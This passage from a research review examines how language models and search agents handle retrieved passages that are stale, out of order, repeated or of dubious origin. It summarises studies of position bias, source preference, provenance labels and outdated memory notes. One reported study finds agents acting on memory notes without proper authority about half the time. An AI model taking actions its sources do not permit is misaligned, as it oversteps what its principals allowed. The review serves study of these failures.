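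The table shows how many percentage points the share of wrong answers rose when the wrong document came before the right one. For comparison, Xiao and Yu ran a version without search, in which all the evidence was in the prompt.

| Model | Rise with search | Rise with all evidence in the prompt | Declined to choose (with search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
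| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

The tenth model, Fable 5, had too many missing responses to show even the direction of the effect. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of trials, and a refusal counts as not giving the wrong answer, so its small figure doesn't mean that it evaluated the evidence well.

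This is the best evidence that rank itself can change an agent's answer, because everything else on the page stayed the same. But the test also made order unusually important. An agent had three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents. After opening both, it had one short document supporting each answer and no good reason to prefer either. Choosing the first was a poor way to break the tie, but the agent wasn't ignoring better evidence.

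In the worked example of the version without search, the prompt held three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one, so a model could follow the majority. That alone might explain why order mattered so little in that version. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two versions offer different evidence.

Their records also show whether an agent opened the document with the right answer. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 trials and never gave the wrong answer. In the other 142 trials, it didn't open that document and was wrong 43% of the time. So order seems to have affected Opus 5 mainly by influencing what it read. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those 193. Similar patterns appeared in the penalty example, where GPT-4o stopped at the false article and GPT-5 read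 the true ones but didn't change its answer.

Searching may differ from reading everything at once because an agent that sees options one at a time can commit itself before it has anything to compare. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which agents shop on behalf of customers. When frontier models chose among three identical businesses in a list of search results, they picked each position about equally often. But when businesses sent them proposals, which arrive one after another, agents accepted the first one 60% to 100% of the time.

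The same thing may happen in a search. A model that receives all the documents at once may compare them, while one that receives them one at a time may stop at the first acceptable answer, especially since a search rarely returns anything like an error message. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it.

A general preference for the top of a list seems a less likely cause. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and language models chose songs from a list with 48 positions. Most of the models showed little position bias, and people showed more. Yet people coped well with Shah and Ozgur's false article, presumably because they also checked other results.

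An early answer can also influence an agent's later searches. In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, the user suggested a wrong name and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because their searches found documents supporting the right answer much less often. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect.

The search tool matched keywords, so a query that included the wrong name returned documents about that name. A false article at the top of the results could have the same effect if the agent took a name or number from it for the next query. However, a model may have reasons to defer to a user's hint but not to a retrieved document, or the reverse.

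### Order in a long prompt

In ordinary RAG, all the passages are in the prompt, so the model doesn't choose what to open. The usual reference on order effects in this setting is *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues. As *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) summarises it, the study moved the document containing the answer around the prompt, and models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3 did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle.

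Shah and Ozgur cite this work in support of their hypothesis, but it supports them only partly, because a U-shaped curve favours the last document as well as the first.

The effect is also fairly small. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, moved one relevant passage around among weakly related ones, and the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B varied by up to 5 points. They then added a "hard distractor", a passage on the right subject that lacks the answer but tends to draw one from the model anyway. Their measure of this is

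$$\mathrm{DE}=1-P(\text{the model declines to answer}\mid \text{question, passage})$$

A distractor counts as hard if this probability exceeds 0.8. In prompts with five passages, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6.1 points in its least influential position and by 7.4 points in its most influential one, with both figures averaged over the same three positions of the relevant passage. Most of the harm came from including the distractor at all.

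Order mattered even less with real search results. Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top five passages in several ways, including two designed to suit the model's position bias. Qwen's accuracy was 68.5% in the original order, 71.0% in a random order, and 71.7% and 70.8% in the two designed orders. None of the arrangements differed significantly from random shuffling, probably because a good retriever puts both helpful passages and hard distractors near the top, so a model with a position bias gives extra weight to both.

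Cao and co-workers at Bloomberg and the University of Michigan reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), 11 models answered 1,500 questions using between 5 and 100 Wikipedia passages. The passages appeared in their original order, reversed or shuffled. For each question and number of passages, the robustness score is

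$$1-2\sigma$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the results across the three orders. All the models averaged more than 80%, and GPT-4o and o3-mini more than 90%.

Those scores are less reassuring than they seem. If each answer counts as right (1) or wrong (0), and one order gives a different result from the other two, σ is about 0.47 and the score is about 0.06. An average of 90% therefore means that order decides whether the answer is right in about 11% of cases, and an average of 80% means about 21%. Overall accuracy barely moves because the gains and losses mostly cancel out, but a customer can still get a wrong answer because of the order in which two passages arrived.

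Nine of the 11 models also did better with the passages in reverse order, which put the top-ranked passage last and nearest the question. Only GPT-4o and o3-mini did better with the normal order. So for most of these models, the top-ranked passage gained no advantage from coming first in the prompt.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the choice of questions. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026) repeated earlier tests with newer models and found that small question sets can hide or exaggerate order effects. The effects also varied with the model and the quality of the search. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* adds that they depend on the type and number of irrelevant documents in the prompt.

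The order of retrieved documents still affects newer models. In a test with questions about images, *BERAG* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL strongly favoured having the right document among the top four of 20. But Hu and Ramachandran found that larger models trusted a stale note less when it came first.

Researchers have changed the order of material in prompts and found that this shifts results by a few points on average. That effect is unlikely to explain GPT-5's 46.9-point drop on its own.

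### What training teaches about passages

A model might favour the top result because doing so was a good strategy in training. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) sets out the argument for a model trained to answer from a stack of documents. Let πᵢ be the share of training questions whose answer was in position *i*, and let *f*ᵢ measure how well the text in position *i* fits the question. The model learns to treat the probability that passage *i* holds the answer as

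$$P(i)=\frac{\pi_i f_i}{\sum_j \pi_j f_j}$$

Suppose the first passage contained the answer in 40% of training questions and the fifth in 5%. If the two passages fit a new question equally well, the first is eight times as likely to contain the answer. That judgement is sound as long as new searches resemble the training data, but it goes badly wrong with the shop's two policies, which fit the question equally well.

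If the answer's position is random during training, every position is equally likely to hold it, so the πᵢ are equal and cancel out. *Make Position Uninformative* trains models with the answer document in a random slot among 20, and the U-shaped curve flattens. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) found that the embedding models used for search also worked best when the evidence was where it had usually appeared in their training data. Training on balanced data left almost no position bias. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), further training on long texts made the model Hunyuan-A13B better at using information from the middle.

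In these experiments, changing the training changed the behaviour, which is good evidence that training can create or remove a position preference. Architecture may also contribute. *Self-Describing Structured Data* cites work that found a preference for early text in models that read left to right, as nearly all current language models do, but not in T5, whose encoder reads in both directions.

Training may also teach models to trust passages in general. Reading-comprehension exercises, a common kind of training data, pair each question with a passage that contains the answer. A model trained only on these has seen only correct passages. In Bayes' rule, that means *r* = 1, so the passage's answer gets a probability of 100%, however confident the model was in another answer.

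In the training recipe of *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the model answers from one to three documents, one of which always contains the answer. The recipe shuffles the documents to avoid teaching a position bias, but it gives the model no practice with sets where no document contains the answer.

Longpre and colleagues have run the closest test of this explanation so far. They trained T5 models on examples with swapped words, which made the models follow passages more. Training data can therefore determine how much a model relies on the text it is given, at least in small models that answer from a single passage.

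The evidence from newer models is mixed. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They gave each model a false statement and checked whether it favoured that statement or its stored answer. After post-training, Qwen3 models favoured the stored answer 12.7 points less often, Ministral-3 Instruct models 20.9 points more often, and Ministral-3 Reasoning models 5.0 points less often. These results suggest that post-training does not generally teach models to believe whatever text they receive.

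For search agents, the explanation remains a guess. Shah and Ozgur suggest that models may have picked up a "read the top result, then answer" habit during instruction tuning. That fits the runs in which GPT-4o stopped after one article, but the researchers did not retrain a model to test this.

### Heads that copy and heads that recall

The last explanation involves attention heads, components of nearly all language models that use selected information from earlier text to help predict the next token. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified "context heads", which make the answer in the prompt more likely, and "memory heads", which do the same for the answer learned in training. On this account, the model gives the passage's answer when the context heads have the stronger effect.

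Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested the division by switching components off and measuring the average change in the probability of an answer *y*:

$$\mathrm{effect}(M)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(y\mid x,\ M\text{ off})-P(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *M* is the component. Gemma-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, was asked for the capitals of countries after it had read a false claim. The claim was either one sentence or a fluent paragraph of supporting detail. The table covers the four attention heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer when the claim was one sentence.

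| Head (layer, number) | Change with one false sentence | Change with a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 points | +4 points |
| 15, 6 | +16 points | +8 points |
| 9, 3 | +13 points | −17 points |
| 13, 5 | +11 points | −13 points |

Two of the four heads reversed their role. For example, removing head 9, 3 made the model more likely to repeat a false sentence but less likely to repeat a false paragraph. A head's effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so it is a mistake to label it permanently as a memory head or a context head.

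Combining the changes didn't work reliably either. With the false paragraph, the model gave the true capital a probability of 3%. Changing the single most helpful component raised this to 12%, and changing the top three raised it to 24%, but changing the top ten raised it to only 14%.

Results from Fouilhé and colleagues also suggest that the balance between memory and context is unstable, though they did not switch off any attention heads. In Qwen3-14B, starting the prompt with "Of course" instead of using a question-and-answer format changed how often the model gave its stored answer by 95 percentage points. Inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between a false claim and the question raised the rate at which Pythia 2.8B repeated the claim from 29% to 93%, but similar filler often had the opposite effect in other model families.

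Intervening on attention heads shows that particular heads can push a small model toward a passage or away from it. These experiments don't explain the effect of rank, because each prompt set one false claim against the model's memory rather than two passages against each other. Shah and Ozgur used invented facts, so GPT-5 had no stored answer for a memory head to supply. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* does look at several documents at once, but it found only a correlation between accuracy and attention to the relevant ones.

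A proper test would switch heads off while two passages disagree, and then swap the passages.

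## What can a model tell about where a passage came from?

A text's provenance covers who wrote and published it, when, in which version, and whether anything has replaced it. A person who doubts a printed policy can check some of this from the letterhead, date and version number. A model can use provenance only if software has put it in the prompt.

Details about where a passage came from may be missing, the model may ignore them, or they may be misleading. Adding source labels to passages fixes only the problem of missing details.

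### What cutting removes

Suppose the passage from the shop's old policy reads, in full, "Customers may return unworn items within 30 days of delivery for a refund." The document it came from had more on the page:

| Left behind in the document | What it would have told the agent |
|---|---|
| Title: "Returns policy, version 3" | There may be other versions |
| "In force from March 2023" | How old the rule is |
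| "Applies to online orders only" | Whether it covers this customer |
| Banner: "Replaced by version 4" | The 30-day limit no longer applies |

The agent needed only the banner to avoid the mistake.

Research systems lose the same details. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) set out to imitate ordinary RAG. They reduced each web page to raw text, compared overlapping 512-token windows with the question, and kept the best match. They did not add the web address, publication date or page headings.

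A system can store such details in separate fields beside each passage, but every later step has to pass them on. If the software sends a reranker only the text, the model may also receive only the text. A compressor, which trims passages to the sentences that bear on the question, can easily drop "In force from March 2023" when the question is about returning a jacket. A summary may also change "version 3 allowed 30 days" to "the shop allows 30 days".

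### Notes that lose their source

An agent with long-term memory regularly condenses old conversations and tool results into short notes. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects information about a claim's source. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories, with both histories in a pair containing the same claim, such as that the user lives in Seattle. In one, the user states the claim. In the other, it comes from a source that lacks the authority to confirm it, such as a third party's report. If both histories produce the note "The user lives in Seattle", an agent that later reads the note can't tell whether it may update the user's profile.

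The study combined seven sets of note-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source had. The other combination avoided this only because it left out all 350 of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models omitted 74.0% of these claims, recorded 17.8% as if they had proper authority, and recorded 8.2% with their status intact. They therefore lost the status of about two-thirds of the claims they recorded. In a separate test that forced models to keep the claim, explicit instructions to record the speaker and any uncertainty reduced this loss to about one in eight.

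Zhan and colleagues then gave agents a note directly, along with a task that depended on it. The table shows how often the agents took the action when the source didn't permit it and when it did, averaged over seven models.

| What the agent received | Acted without permission | Acted with permission |
|---|---|---|
| Bare note | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Bare note and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
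| Note that describes its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Bare note with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Note that describes its source, with a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With a bare note, the agents acted about equally often in both cases because they had no information to tell the cases apart. The general warning made them act less often but no more selectively. Describing the source in words supplied that information, but the agents still took the forbidden action 40.5% of the time. The labels worked much better, perhaps because they classify a note by what it may be used for, while a description leaves the model to work that out. But GPT-5.4 mini still acted without permission 33.1% of the time when it had a bare note with a correct label.

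Labeling can be automated. In a full run from conversation to action, Qwen3.7-Max identified the message behind each note, and software assigned a label based on who had sent it. Forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases without labels to none with them, while permitted actions went from 139 to 140.

This would help the shop less than one would expect from the numbers, because the labels record who made a claim and both returns policies come from the same document store. The study's rules give the lowest label to anything that arrives through a tool, so an agent could not act on either policy without further approval. If the operator approves the document store as a source, both policies get the higher label.

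### Judging by the words alone

Without a label, a model can judge where a passage came from only by its wording. Wan and colleagues studied which wording persuades models, using contentious yes-or-no questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each prompt contained one passage for "yes" and one for "no". A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

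They then had a language model edit the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect on the win rate or lowered it, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Making a passage look more relevant helped, and just opening it with a statement that it was about the question raised its win rate substantially.

By that standard, the old returns policy is excellent evidence because it directly addresses the customer's question. The five models date from 2023 or earlier, though, and a passage's similarity to the question predicted its win rate for all of them except GPT-4, the strongest.

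This study shows that models ignored some signs of credibility in the text, though people sometimes take it to show that models ignore credibility altogether. The prompts didn't identify the publishers, so the models could not favor a health agency over a blog. Later work, including the DRUID experiments on real evidence, suggests that models do respond to sources when the prompt identifies them.

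### Which sources models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of the source's name. They made pairs of tables about fictional entities, such as people, buildings and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. Because the facts were invented and the tables had no prose style, the model had no good reason other than the source to prefer either table. The sources were also invented: newspapers, government offices, named individuals, and social media accounts such as "@GrantedMortal7505".

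The measure is the change in the probability of an answer when the sources appear:

$$\mathrm{SP}=P(A\mid \text{sources named})-P(A\mid \text{no sources})$$

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 60% when A is attributed to a government office and the alternative to a social media account, its preference for the government source is 10 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs, with the tables shown in both orders.

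All 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, preferred a table with a source to one marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government sources first and newspapers second, followed by individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government sources and newspapers above the other two. The models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

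The ranking held when the researchers reworded the prompts or let the models decline to answer. When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually expressed the same preference more strongly, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they significantly favored the opposite source. A developer who asks a model which sources it trusts can therefore get a misleading answer.

Repetition was far more harmful. When the table from a social media account appeared twice and the government's table once, every model switched to the social media version. The average shift was 30.0 points when both copies came from one account and 33.9 when they came from two. But when the researchers printed the table once and named both accounts above it, the shift was only 6.2 points. The models responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of sources behind it.

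Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues had more success retraining a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. This retraining and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source faced an unattributed table, and kept 72.5% of the model's original preference for the government source. It also worked on kinds of sources that weren't in the training examples.

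These experiments used short tables and forced the models to choose an answer without reasoning first. They also tested consistency rather than judgement, because a government office can be wrong. In the shop, both policies would come from the same official source, so preferring official sources would not help.

### The SMeL Test

Media literacy also includes knowing when to use no source at all. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested this with invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. GPT-4o wrote documents about them in the style of Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan fiction site, along with rambling texts of unknown origin. Each document carried the web address of its supposed source, and the prompt told the model being tested to evaluate sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

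The test has three tasks. In the first, the only document that contains the answer is a dubious one among 15 irrelevant ones, and the model should reply "I don't know". In the second, a reliable document and an unreliable one give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one. In the third, the model writes a summary and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable document.

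The researchers tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of various sizes, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several OpenAI models. The table gives error rates for four of them, averaged over the 4chan, fan fiction and unknown documents. Most figures use 600 invented subjects per pairing, though some Gemini tests used fewer.

| Model | Dubious source alone | Dubious against reliable | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
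| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 17.3% | 30.9% |
| o4-mini | 97.4% | 3.5% | 31.2% |
| o3 | 99.7% | 6.1% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 6.9% | 10.0% |

The first two columns show that o3 nearly always chose an encyclopaedia over a 4chan post when it could compare them, but repeated the post's figure 99% of the time when it had only the post. Models seem to use the source to choose between answers, and much less to decide whether to answer.

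The prompt may explain part of the failure in the first task. It allowed only the answer or "I don't know", so models couldn't reply "According to a 4chan post, $9.5 billion". "Less trustworthy" is also a comparison, and the models had no better document on the subject. But a budget figure from fan fiction hardly answers a factual question, and Gemini's lower error rate shows that a model could follow the prompt at least some of the time.

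Larger models in the same family did not clearly do better, while reasoning models were much better at resolving contradictions. They still made odd errors. In one case, Gemini wrote while planning a summary that fan fiction is "not a factual source", then included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that only the fan fiction mentioned. According to Ahdritz and Kleiman, all the models could identify the better sources when asked, so the problem is acting on that judgement.

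The researchers repeated the second task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting a contradictory detail such as the color of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20.3% on the invented documents (including those from Reddit) to 28.8%, and Gemini's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%. However, the researchers counted "I don't know" as an error here, and Gemini gave that reply about 22% of the time. Most of its errors were therefore refusals to choose, which is reasonable when two news reports disagree on such a detail.

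These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The result for a lone source matters most for the shop, because the old policy may be the only source the agent has, and it is much more reputable than a 4chan post.

### Learning from text without labels

Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the weakness begins in training. Most of the documents that models learn from have no record of their source, so models have to tell sources apart by style. Training also rarely presents two documents on the same subject together, so models get little practice comparing accounts.

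The higher error rates on real news fit this explanation, since a fake news article imitates the style of a real one. But Wan and colleagues found that a more scholarly style barely made a passage more convincing, and Schuster and colleagues found clear preferences among sources even when style could play no part. Style can't be the whole explanation, and models probably also learn about sources from what people write about those sources. Nobody has yet trained two otherwise identical assistants, one with source labels and one without, to see which judges retrieved text better.

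Experiments have only partly addressed this question. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text that began with a code for its origin, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum. Many web pages began with their full address, and the model learned to continue an address with suitable text, even if the address was invented. A made-up CNN link about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced a story about George W. Bush when the link was dated 2007, Barack Obama when it was dated 2014 and Donald Trump when it was dated 2018. The date helped the model name the right president but did not make the story true. In the story for September 2007, Bush meets Tony Blair, who had left office that June.

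The same model can estimate which source a statement *x* resembles. With *c* for the source code, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c\mid x)\propto P(x\mid c)\,P(c)$$

Keskar and colleagues gave every source the same starting probability *P*(*c*), so the ranking depends on how likely the text is given each source. For "Global warming is a lie." with a full stop, the top three were Reddit forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracy theories and science. Without the full stop, the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three and a forum for simple explanations came first. They warn that this kind of attribution does not measure truth.

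Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to make a model cite the documents it had learned from. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 documents of invented biographical facts, giving each document an identifier. Putting the identifier once at the start or end of a document worked poorly, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document rather than to any single fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked better. On questions about documents left out of the citation training, the model answered 88.8% correctly, and its first-choice citation was the right document for 47.3% of those correct answers. The repetition added about 80% more training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

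The best evidence that labels help training in general comes from Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average test score of one trained the ordinary way on 50% more text. But replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit came from showing which documents belonged together, which doesn't require meaningful names.

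Follow-up studies found further limits to the benefit. *URLs Help, Topics Guide (2025)* found that web addresses sped up training but scores for a document's quality did not, and *Beyond URLs (2025)* found that only fine-grained labels sped it up. In experiments with an artificial language, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training? (2025)* found that labels improved results on long prompts but not on short ones, because the model became worse at inferring the missing label from a short text.

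Training with labels also creates a new way to mislead a model. When Gao and colleagues put web addresses before test questions, the model scored 60.9% on a common-sense test with a trivia site's address, 53.6% with 4chan's and 54.7% with none. Invented addresses such as www.factquizmaster.com also raised the average score. Adding an address is useful for steering a model, but the model had no way to check whether the address was genuine.

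### Whether labels are enough

Most labels in a shop's document store will have been added in good faith, but they can still mislead. If the shop moves its help pages to a new website, every page, including the old returns policy, may get a new "last updated" date. The incomplete amendment record that misled the graders of internet standards was a similar label, because it looked official but was wrong on the one point that mattered.

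How much a label helps depends mostly on how often it misses a stale passage. Let *s* be the share of passages that are stale, *a* the share of stale passages wrongly marked "current", and *b* the share of current passages correctly marked so. Then

$$P(\text{stale}\mid\text{"current"})=\frac{s\,a}{s\,a+(1-s)\,b}$$

Suppose 5% of the shop's passages are stale and every current passage is labeled correctly. If one in ten stale passages is wrongly labeled "current", the label lowers the risk that a passage is stale from 5% to about 0.5%. If eight in ten are mislabeled, the risk is still about 4%, and a model that trusts the label will be more confident for almost no reason.

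The higher figure is plausible because whoever forgot to delete the old policy probably also forgot to change its label. An automatic credibility score wouldn't remove the problem, since both policies come from the same shop.

An agent therefore needs provenance to tell the two policies apart, but provenance isn't sufficient. The agent also has to act on it, and the SMeL Test shows that it may not do so even when it can rank the sources correctly. Somebody also has to keep the provenance up to date. The label "current" was correct when the software stored the 30-day policy. Splitting the document more carefully couldn't have recorded that a newer policy replaced it, because that happened later. The shop needs a record of which version is in force and a rule that makes the agent check that record before it issues a refund.

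## Does a model notice that a passage is out of date?

An agent may tell a customer a shop's old return period because its search never returned the new policy. It may also have both policies in its prompt and answer from the old one. Better search can help only with the first problem.

Let *u* be the share of questions for which the update reaches the prompt, *e*₁ the error rate on those questions and *e*₀ the error rate on the rest. The overall error rate is

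$$E=u\,e_1+(1-u)\,e_0$$

The term *u e*₁ covers unused updates and (1 − *u*) *e*₀ covers missed ones. Most tests report only *E*, but *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to separate the two for LightMem, a system that stores and retrieves an agent's notes about its user. On questions that asked directly whether an old fact about the user still held, LightMem retrieved the update 77.5% of the time, and 56.1% of the answers were still wrong when it did. Unused updates account for about 43 points of its 63% error rate, and missed updates for about 20. Perfect search would have lowered the error rate only to about 56%, assuming the model used the extra updates no better than the others.

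### A stale passage that nothing contradicts

An agent that misses the update may have only the old passage. Hu and Ramachandran tested this with tasks like the room booking, but without the calendar entry. The stored note gives Room A, although the meeting has moved to Room B. Across 150 scenarios, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters followed the stale value 92%, 99%, 100% and 100% of the time, respectively. Letting the models reason before answering did not help. The smallest model's rate rose to 99%, and the largest stayed at 100%.

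The models had to pick one of three options, and the note was their only evidence. A human assistant with the same note would probably book Room A too, so it would be harsh to call this carelessness.

Murshed gave two models a single outdated statement about a real fact, such as a cyclist's former team, and asked for the current value. Without the statement, Qwen2.5 14B answered 8.8% of the questions correctly and GLM-4.6 answered 24.4%. With it, both scored 0%. Adding the year, which could have raised doubt about the statement, barely changed the scores (0.2% and 0%). Only answers containing the current value counted as correct, so a cautious reply such as "I only know his team as of 2016" would also have scored zero. Even so, the models lost the correct answers they gave without the statement.

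A careful reader could do something with a lone date. If a kind of fact changes once every *T* years on average, and changes are equally likely at any time, the chance that a passage is still current after *t* years is

$$P(\text{still current})=e^{-t/T}$$

Suppose the shop changes its returns policy every three years on average and the policy in the retrieved passage took effect in March 2023. By December 2026, the chance that it still applies is about 29%, which is a strong reason to search again. The model can work out that chance only if it has the policy's effective date, today's date and a rough estimate of how often shops change their policies.

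### When the current value is also in the prompt

In their other 150 scenarios, Hu and Ramachandran added a dated calendar entry with the right room, so that the model had a conflict to detect. They began with a plain stale note and made it more misleading in three stages, partly by making it look more recent. The table gives the share of cases in which each model followed the note.

| Model size | No calendar entry | Plain note | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
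|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 92% | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 99% | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 100% | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

With a plain note, the three larger models almost always chose the room listed in the calendar. At the last stage, the 8-billion-parameter model booked Room A every time, although the calendar entry still listed Room B. It also sent a traveller to gate A4 when the current information listed B12.

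The larger models did worst on the most misleading notes. Hu and Ramachandran suggest that these models may read details such as dates more accurately, and so be misled more by false ones, but they can't rule out other differences between the models. To find out which features mattered, the researchers ran every scenario in all 16 combinations of four features: whether the note had a label identifying it as a note, whether its date was older or newer than the calendar entry's, whether its source sounded official, and whether it came first or last. Each feature's effect is the average reliance rate *R* in the eight combinations with the misleading setting, minus the average in the other eight:

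$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{\text{misleading}}R-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{\text{other}}R$$

| Change to the stale note | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | +23 points | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Newer date | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

The date had the largest effect on the two larger models. A note dated one day after the calendar entry had nearly as much effect as one dated much later. A separate check confirmed that these models could read the dates correctly. Their choice is also easier to defend than the 100% figure might make it seem, because a newer note could mean that the meeting had moved and nobody had updated the calendar. The note's date was false, though, as the date on the old returns policy would be after a website move.

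These averages can hide effects that depend on a combination of features. In a follow-up test of the date effect, restoring the label removed the jump in reliance. But it can't have done so in every combination, because unlabelled notes could account for at most 50 of the 56 points in the 8-billion-parameter model.

In both the Qwen and Llama families, the larger models relied more on a stale note when it came last than when it came first. Putting the note first made the two larger Qwen models less likely to follow it and the smallest one more likely. In the Llama models, putting it first lowered reliance by 12 points at 3 billion parameters and 25 points at 8 billion, but made no detectable difference at 1 billion.

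Most of these scenarios present the stale value as an agent's memory, so Hu and Ramachandran also presented the same wrong value as a retrieved document or an earlier message. The smallest model followed the value 62% of the time when it appeared in a document, 31% in a memory and 22% in a message. The differences were much smaller in the larger models, and the 8-billion-parameter model followed it no more than about 3% of the time in any form. The weakness is therefore not limited to memory, and small models can be more likely to follow a stale value when it appears in a document.

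### Adding dates or removing the stale item

Hu and Ramachandran compared three ways of presenting the same conflict between a stale value and a current one. One prompt gave both values with nothing to distinguish them, another gave both with their sources and dates, and a third gave only the current value.

| Model size | Both values, unmarked | Source and date added | Stale value removed |
|---|---|---|---|
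| 0.6 billion | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Low accuracy is expected in the unmarked version, since even a perfect reader could only guess between the two values. Sources and dates supplied the missing information, and the two larger models used it well. The size of the benefit is uncertain, with a plausible range of 38 to 70 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

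Dates affected the larger models most, helping when they were correct and doing harm when they were false. When a stale note was dated one day newer than the current value, marking the current value as authoritative lowered reliance on the note by 42 points at 4 billion parameters and 33 points at 8 billion, but by only 6 and 0 points in the two smaller models. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes increased reliance on the note, perhaps because the note looked like the newest source.

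Removing the stale value worked best, but it requires knowing which value is stale. The 95–100% figures are therefore an upper limit on what a perfect filter could achieve.

The study's models all have at most 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen models differ in training as well as size. The scenarios come from 33 templates that the researchers reviewed themselves. Because the calendar entry is fixed text, the results don't show how a frontier agent with live tools would behave.

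### One outdated statement among four

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of text the same, so that any harm from an outdated statement could not come merely from the space it took up in the prompt. Their test used numbered statements, with a higher-numbered statement replacing a lower-numbered one on the same subject. One statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. They explained the numbering in the prompt and told the model to follow the statements even where they contradict ordinary knowledge, so the right answer is Kyd.

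For each of 74 questions, each model received the newest statement with three unrelated ones. The researchers then replaced one of the unrelated statements with an outdated one that conflicted with the newest. Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers fell from 74 to 33 (44.6%), and the larger Qwen3-14B's fell from 74 to 65 (87.8%). In all 50 answers that became wrong, the model gave the outdated value.

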